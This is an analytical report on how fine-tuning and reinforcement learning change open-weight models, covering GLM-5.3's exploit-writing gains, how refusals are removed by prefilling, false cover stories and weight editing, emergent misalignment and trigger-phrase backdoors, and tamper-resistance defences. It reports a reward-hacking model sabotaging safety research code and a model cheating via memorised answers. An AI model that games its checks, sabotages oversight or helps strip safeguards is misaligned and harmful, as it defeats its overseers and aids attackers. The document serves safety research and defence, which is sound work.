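Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, nine times the base model's 5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

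*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models more reliable at what they could already do but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, by contrast, extended that range.

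*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also supports this view. It reports that a Qwen mathematics model trained with random rewards improved by about 21 points on a standard test, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had. The effect largely disappeared with Llama and with OLMo, an open-source model, which limits what one can conclude from Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on such scores altogether. Given the first 60% of a question from the same test, Qwen could complete the wording exactly more than half the time, so it had probably seen the questions in pre-training.

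Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts at a question with a whole-number answer can reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. On AIME, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model regardless of how many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem and read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest questions themselves. Most of those questions had at least one valid solution, but the sample was small.

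In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argued instead that earlier runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many kinds of logic puzzle. The trained model solved some types of puzzle that the starting model had failed at every attempt. It improved most where the starting model was weakest. In mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, the range of solvable problems sometimes stayed the same or even shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had reported.

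Rewards can do more than reinforce existing skills. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules and the results of its own games. A language model has to happen on a good answer before a reward can reinforce it, so short training runs on familiar problems will mostly improve skills the model already has. Long runs on varied tasks that range from easy to hard can let it build new skills from those it has just learned. The evidence fits this account better than either side's headline claim.

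Fine-tuning can also give a model what is in practice a new capability just by making it more reliable. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task finishes the task about once in a thousand tries. If training raises the chance to 95% per step, the agent finishes about 60% of the time. Many jobs that people would pay for, and most computer intrusions, require many steps in a row.

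### What post-training did to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of post-training making an open-weight model much more dangerous. It has the same base model and architecture as GLM-5.2, so any difference in skill comes from the additional training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces. It needed more workplaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built many of them. Other agents graded the attempts, and a grader's verdict counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

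Some of the tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws in software. Z.ai wanted that skill but had not aimed for so large an improvement in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its protections. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

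By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, where a model has to find a flaw and confirm it by making the software fail, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% but below Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

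The CyberGym result is the less alarming of the two, because a crash is often harmless. In *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, the Italian company noze (2026) points out that the test's creators got 759 crashes when they searched for new flaws, and that manual checking confirmed nine flaws. ExploitBench tests something closer to what an attacker needs. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage toward complete control.

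Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judge its skill at building complete exploits to be comparable with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had confined to selected organisations in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, a summary for the hosting company Donweb, gives the numbers behind this judgement:

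| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | not given | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Full hijack of a program, 100 tasks | none | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |

The bottom row is the most informative about fine-tuning, since GLM-5.2 never succeeded and its successor sometimes did. The training may have added the skill or made a rare success more common, though the difference matters little to anyone worried about attacks. Finding out which happened would require giving GLM-5.2 hundreds of attempts at each task, the approach Yue and colleagues used in mathematics.

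Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own most capable models, so it has an interest in showing that an unrestricted rival model is dangerous. But others reached similar conclusions. In its 17 September assessment, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

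The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores on a separate test, in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can be enough to spot the change without understanding the flaw.

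A model can't find flaws that nobody had published by recalling them from memory. In a one-day trial at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser with less than an hour of a security expert's attention. It combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Epoch AI later obtained a similar result with Firefox.

A laboratory with specialist staff made this model, and a hobbyist training an adapter could not have. Training even a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 would take a large server, as with GLM-5. Reinforcement learning also needs task environments, which Z.ai's own staff could not build fast enough by hand. But once Z.ai published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could use or adapt the finished capability without repeating the training. The model came with protections that Fasano and colleagues describe as too weak to limit misuse.

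### Whether attacks followed

In a 6 October essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, expected warnings of unprecedented harm from current open models to prove wrong. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the original Mythos had leaked in April. The leak would have led to more incidents, but by accelerating existing trends.

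Later in October, software makers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws, including some affecting GitLab, a popular code-hosting service. People began to call the month "Black October", and at the end of it the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert also conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a costly change in how the whole industry maintains software.

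None of the October disclosures has been shown to involve GLM-5.3, and a wave of disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. The article also reports that hackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but it doesn't name the model. That attack was reported before GLM-5.3's weights were released, so the attackers can't have been running a downloaded copy of it.

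The lack of attacks attributed to open models is weaker evidence than Lambert's first essay made it seem. Lambert observed that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. That is partly because Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of how customers use their models and publish reports when they catch a hacker. Nobody keeps such records for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's own server, and the code it writes may not show which model wrote it. People would have noticed an attack large enough to disable public infrastructure whatever its source, so the absence of one in autumn 2026 is evidence against the most extreme predictions, but it is little help in judging whether ordinary intrusions rose moderately.

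Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Lambert points out that, in the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to get victims to the malicious page and make use of the stolen files. These later steps become less of an obstacle as models get better at carrying them out, an ability that Irregular's multistage scenarios measure.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that defenders have 4 to 7 months between a capability's arrival in closed models and its arrival in open ones. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

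The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran the model ten times on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on few simulated networks. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders, so success on them overstates what a model could do against a well-defended company.

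CAISI (2026) reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Open models may be catching up faster in hacking than in general, perhaps because programs can check hacking results automatically, which provides plenty of rewards for reinforcement learning.

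AISI warned that its estimate might not hold. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances it had ever recorded, and it couldn't tell whether open models would reproduce them as quickly. In July, open models still didn't seem to have matched those advances. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it took complete control of the target on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the best American models 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

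Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models performed similarly on Anthropic's tests, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag. So the lag had not grown after the April advances, at least in building exploits.

The open model's lower price narrows the gap further for attackers who need many attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at list prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI tested the open models largely as released, without trying to improve their performance, and says this probably underestimates them slightly. The same weights can gain new skills after release if someone with enough computing power and the right tasks continues the training, as Z.ai did with its own model.

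## What fine-tuning does to refusals trained into a model

Training that adds a skill to a model changes the same weights that produce its refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters can therefore weaken refusals without meaning to, and someone who wants GLM-5.3's help with an attack can weaken them on purpose. Refusals are fragile partly because, in many models, they depend on the first few words of the answer.

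### Why refusals depend on the opening words

To teach refusal, developers show the model dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, then reward it for declining. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked at what this training changes. They compared the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained versions, which had no safety training. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

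The chat version of Llama 2 began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then gave the pretrained models similar openings to continue. Pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without an opening, but to 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretrained models have learned from their training text how to continue a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect just by making those first words likely.

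To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues went through harmful answers one token at a time and measured how far the two versions' predictions differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next token w, q(w) is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the safety-trained model gives a refusal word a 96% chance of coming first, and the pretrained model gives it 10%. Grouping all other tokens into a single alternative makes D about 2. If the two models give the same probabilities by the twentieth token, D is zero there. The real models followed this pattern, with large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones later.

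A model trained this way has little to stop it from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50%. Ordinary safety training never covers this situation. People who write example answers don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, which nearly always open with a refusal, so training rarely penalises what it would do after a harmful opening.

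The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. Training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong, and a model that always opens by refusing is most wrong about the first few words of a compliant answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

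Developers can train models to refuse even after an answer has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which cut harmful completions after a 20-token harmful opening from about 56% to about 3%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing the order of the training examples. Its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. Models also seem to retain information about whether an answer is harmful after they have failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal state at that marker clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and more clearly as the answer got longer.

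### Losing refusals by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on three widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from less than 1% to between 16% and 19%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its rate rose from about 5% to over 30% after training on one of the collections.

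They suggested two causes. One is forgetting, the same process that makes a model lose general knowledge when it is trained on code. The other is that a dataset in which the assistant always complies teaches the model to do the same.

Some fine-tuning tasks weaken refusals much more than others. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, which is close to what the hospital wants, and harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on school arithmetic raised them only to 3.3%. The choice of examples also matters. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless-looking examples picked as likely to weaken refusals, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 examples picked at random. So a hospital can't assume its training run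 was safe just because its letters are harmless.

Some of the loss comes from careless training. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better training settings, such as the learning rate, and the models did their new tasks as well as before. The researchers used a crude method to judge whether answers were unsafe, searching for typical refusal phrases, but the result suggests that some early studies overstated how much careful fine-tuning weakens refusals.

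How much losing refusals matters depends on who can use the model. At Erlangen, a physician logs in, gives the model notes and gets back a letter, so a missing refusal would rarely matter. It would matter more in a chatbot for patients. It would also matter more if the hospital uploaded the model, because people who build on it will probably find no safety results on its model card.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

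Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to refusal. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it a few open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were hostile to human interests, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. An open-weight Qwen model trained in the same way gave them about 5% of the time.

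In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code, but the broader misbehaviour did not appear. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant (that it would quietly harm the person it was helping) as well as from the code itself.

Other researchers soon produced the effect with smaller models and training data on other subjects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, and a single rank-1 adapter caused it in a larger model.

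In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned models on a mix of correct and incorrect advice. They found that broad misbehaviour began when between a quarter and three-quarters of the examples were wrong, depending on the subject. A hospital's archive of physicians' letters with occasional mistakes is well below that range. They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

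Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem when the model learns to cheat its scoring procedure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents describing how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks it could pass that way. When they later had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of the spread to other behaviour, much as the security class had in Betley and colleagues' control. A hospital that uses GRPO with a checking script also has a practical reason to close loopholes, because a model can cheat the script without learning to read tumour stages.

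### Remedies and their cost in usefulness

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusal into the training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that including a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the total, made Llama models substantially safer with little effect on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. That would be a problem in a hospital, where staff have good reason to ask about lethal doses.

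Safety examples from the user's own field may avoid some of this. Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,800 medical examples for *MedSafetyBench*, covering requests that would breach professional ethics. Publicly available medical models did poorly on the benchmark, and fine-tuning on its examples made them safer while preserving their medical performance.

Safety training seems to weaken reasoning models more than other models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of dangerous requests. Training it on short, direct refusals brought this below 1% but lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 points. Training it on examples with reasoning before the refusal lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time. The short refusals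 may have taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tried limiting what fine-tuning can change instead. Since refusals depend on the opening tokens, their method penalises any large shift in the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer almost free. They tested it on the Llama 2 chat model, which gave 1.5% harmful answers before any fine-tuning:

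| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School arithmetic | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

For summaries, this looks like a good trade-off, because the model kept nearly all of its new skill. In arithmetic, where there was little safety to recover, the model lost more than a quarter of its improvement from fine-tuning. The method may also work poorly for some tasks, such as those where the first token is the whole answer.

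Whatever remedy a hospital uses, it should test the model again after training. Putting a few hundred harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter model takes little GPU time, and free test sets exist. But a single test can mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after small changes to the training setup. It is therefore worth repeating the test on the exact model that will go into service.

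A refusal test would also miss much of what Betley and colleagues found. Their models still refused most plainly harmful requests, far more often than models trained to comply with them, but their misalignment showed in answers to open questions. One version was trained to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A hospital that trains a model on its own records has little reason to expect a hidden trigger, but one that builds on a model fine-tuned by a stranger can't rule one out by testing.

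### How reliably deliberate changes remove refusals

All of these remedies depend on the person doing the training, and someone who wants the refusals gone won't use them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals hold up against such a person in 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five of them were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist modification.

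The benchmark applies nine kinds of modification to each model. Two fine-tune it on harmless data, to imitate an ordinary user, and six fine-tune it on harmful data. The last alters the model's internal calculations as it answers, without changing its weights. Earlier studies had often tried only one arbitrary group of settings, which can make a model look more robust than it is, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and modification and kept the most damaging one.

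They scored every altered model twice. The safety score, from an existing test called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for an answer that complies fully and is specific and convincing. The capability score is the share of correct answers on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. With θ for the original weights, θ′ for the altered ones, H for the harmfulness score and C for capability, each search looked for the

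largest H(θ′) for which C(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × C(θ)

so a trial that cost the model more than a tenth of its original capability score did not count.

Every model failed, with a worst result above 0.74 for each and between 0.86 and 0.90 for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences. Those defences mostly made little difference. The most damaging modification averaged 0.84 across the models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as damaging, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Removing refusals therefore takes no special technique and no more memory than the hospital's own training run.

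In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning than smaller ones. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion and 0.81 at 8 billion.

Harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Even 0.35 overstates the damage a hospital should expect, because the benchmark reports the worst of 40 attempts and a hospital would train once with sensible settings.

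The models in TamperBench are too weak to be of much help in a serious attack, which makes the tests of GLM-5.3 more worrying. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, breaks the results down, with 50 attempts for each technique:

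| What the tester did | How often GLM-5.3 complied | The same approach to Claude through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a false cover story | 64% | Claude refused |
| Started the model's reasoning for it | 92% | The service does not allow it |
| Removed refusals from the weights | 100% | Customers do not have the weights |

The 64% comes from only 50 attempts and could easily be 10 points too high or too low, but the ranking is what one would expect. Only the first row tests Claude's refusals. In the other two, Anthropic's control of the service protects Claude, and that control can change. Qi, Panda and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic then let customers write the start of Claude's answers.

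Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, removing GLM-5.3's refusals, according to Vonk. The model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. A criminal group could easily afford that, and most people would not have to pay it, because altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. Running a model of that size still requires data-centre hardware.

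Many users would not need an altered version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor by prompting alone. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require a working attack without mentioning any intent to harm. Security researchers make the same requests for good reasons, so a developer that trained the model to decline them would lose legitimate users.

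GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without any, as a self-hosting user would run them. The comparison therefore shows how much protection a user would meet in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of trained-in refusals. CAISI did not try removing GLM-5.2's refusals and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

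### How much ability an altered model keeps

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if its answers are useful, and removing refusals can severely damage a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the requirement that a model stay capable and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The altered model complied with dangerous requests but had lost most of the knowledge it would need to help with them. Checking capability during the process can prevent this, as shown by the main TamperBench results, which all come from models that kept at least 90% of their original score.

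The harmfulness score reflects both how willing a model is to answer and how good its answers are. After malicious fine-tuning, the chat versions of Llama 3 scored higher than the pretrained versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. Both refused about equally often, so the chat versions apparently scored higher because they gave better answers, not because they were easier to alter. The order was reversed for Qwen3. After malicious changes, the 4-billion-parameter chat version averaged 0.76 and the pretrained version 0.84, because the chat version refused more often and gave worse answers.

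Researchers are beginning to understand why so much ability survives when refusals are removed. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each model, refusal depended largely on one narrow feature of its internal activity, and suppressing that feature had little effect on most tests of ability. Knowledge of chemistry or software is spread much more widely through the weights, so a change aimed at refusal can leave most of it intact.

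Jailbreak prompts often reduce a model's ability more than changing its weights does. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this without asking for anything dangerous. They trained models to refuse mathematics questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers, which they could mark right or wrong. Some jailbreaks lowered accuracy by as much as 92%. CAISI similarly found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. People with the weights can avoid this loss by changing them, so they can get better answers as well as fewer refusals.

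Vonk reports that Anthropic found no drop in the altered GLM-5.3's performance on science questions. This is good evidence that the model kept its general knowledge, but weaker evidence that it kept its hacking ability, because small losses of reliability at each step of a hack add up. Running ExploitBench on the altered version would test that ability more directly.

TamperBench has a similar gap. Hossain and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro to measure capability partly because, when its score fell by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by that much too. But those other skills could still decline when the MMLU-Pro score holds steady. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to answers that sound convincing, even though a convincing recipe can be wrong. The results show that fine-tuning removes refusals and mostly preserves general ability,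 but they don't measure how much a particular altered model would actually help someone planning an attack.

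## Methods meant to keep safeguards in place after modification

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make other people include safety examples when they fine-tune the model. Any protection must therefore be in the weights at release and survive later training. Researchers have tried to build such protection mainly by simulating attacks while they train the model and by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

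The defender's goal has three parts. Let θ stand for the released weights, H for harmfulness, C for general capability, and U for the score on a new task that someone wants the model to learn. The defender wants

H(a(θ)) to stay low for every modification a that costs no more than a budget B

C(θ) to stay high

U(f(θ)) to stay high for every legitimate fine-tuning run f

The goal caps the attacker's training budget because no safeguard can survive unlimited training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) gives 500 updates as an example. It excludes attackers with enough compute for a large share of the original pre-training, because they could train an unprotected model of their own. The condition on C rules out the useless solution of overwriting the weights with noise. The condition on U matters to users like the Erlangen department,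 since a hospital can't adapt a model that resists all further training.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be durable. In each round after that, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 updates, as an attacker would. It measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original so that the same kind of attack achieves less. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 rounds. The program searches for the weights θ that minimise

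λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks with different training data. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is low when the original model is still useful, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biology, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1. The second term is itself a sum:

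L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

L_LM is the usual prediction error on harmless text. The other part is the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text, h(θ), and its activity before this training began, h(θ₀). The objective has no term for U, so it does not directly preserve the ability to fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes.

Calculating exactly how a change in the weights θ would alter the result of an attack's 64 updates would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so it calculates the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original.

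The choice of L_TR affected how long the safeguards withstood simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues chose to maximise entropy, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens. After enough training with this choice, the simulated attacks failed throughout their 64 updates. When L_TR instead maximised the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply over the first few updates, but the simulated attacker then recovered quickly.

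The researchers tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert topics close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they tested RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge after training.

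| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR clearly withstood attacks better than RMU, but it lowered the general knowledge score by about 11 points. The average scores after attack overstate its protection, because an attacker can try several approaches and keep the best result. In biology, six of the 26 attacks brought the score back above 50%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up unevenly against parameter-efficient training, which includes LoRA.

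TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary chat model complied with 72.5% of harmful requests and the TAR version with 63.9%. Before any attack, the TAR version scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR's results were less stable than they had looked, because the outcome after 1,000 updates depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this by repeating one attack five times with the examples in a different order each time. The safeguard held for about 500 updates in every run, but the results diverged after that. They also found that a Hugging Face data-loading tool had used a default random seed instead of the one they chose, so runs that were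 meant to differ could have used the same examples in the same order.

This variation favours the attacker, who needs only one successful run. It also makes published comparisons unreliable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a new defence, BECON, with an older one called RepNoise, which makes a model's internal activity on harmful text resemble noise. In three repeats of one attack, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37, while BECON had 27, 25 and 25. The paper's main comparison used only the first repeat, the only one in which RepNoise did better. Qi, Wei and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any of these methods in their current state.

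### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning can quickly restore a skill that post-training has only suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology at all. If this works, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge from scratch.

Their filter has two stages. The researchers first had a Llama model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to threats. The first stage searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents selects which of the rest to discard. Because most documents need only a text search, the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model did.

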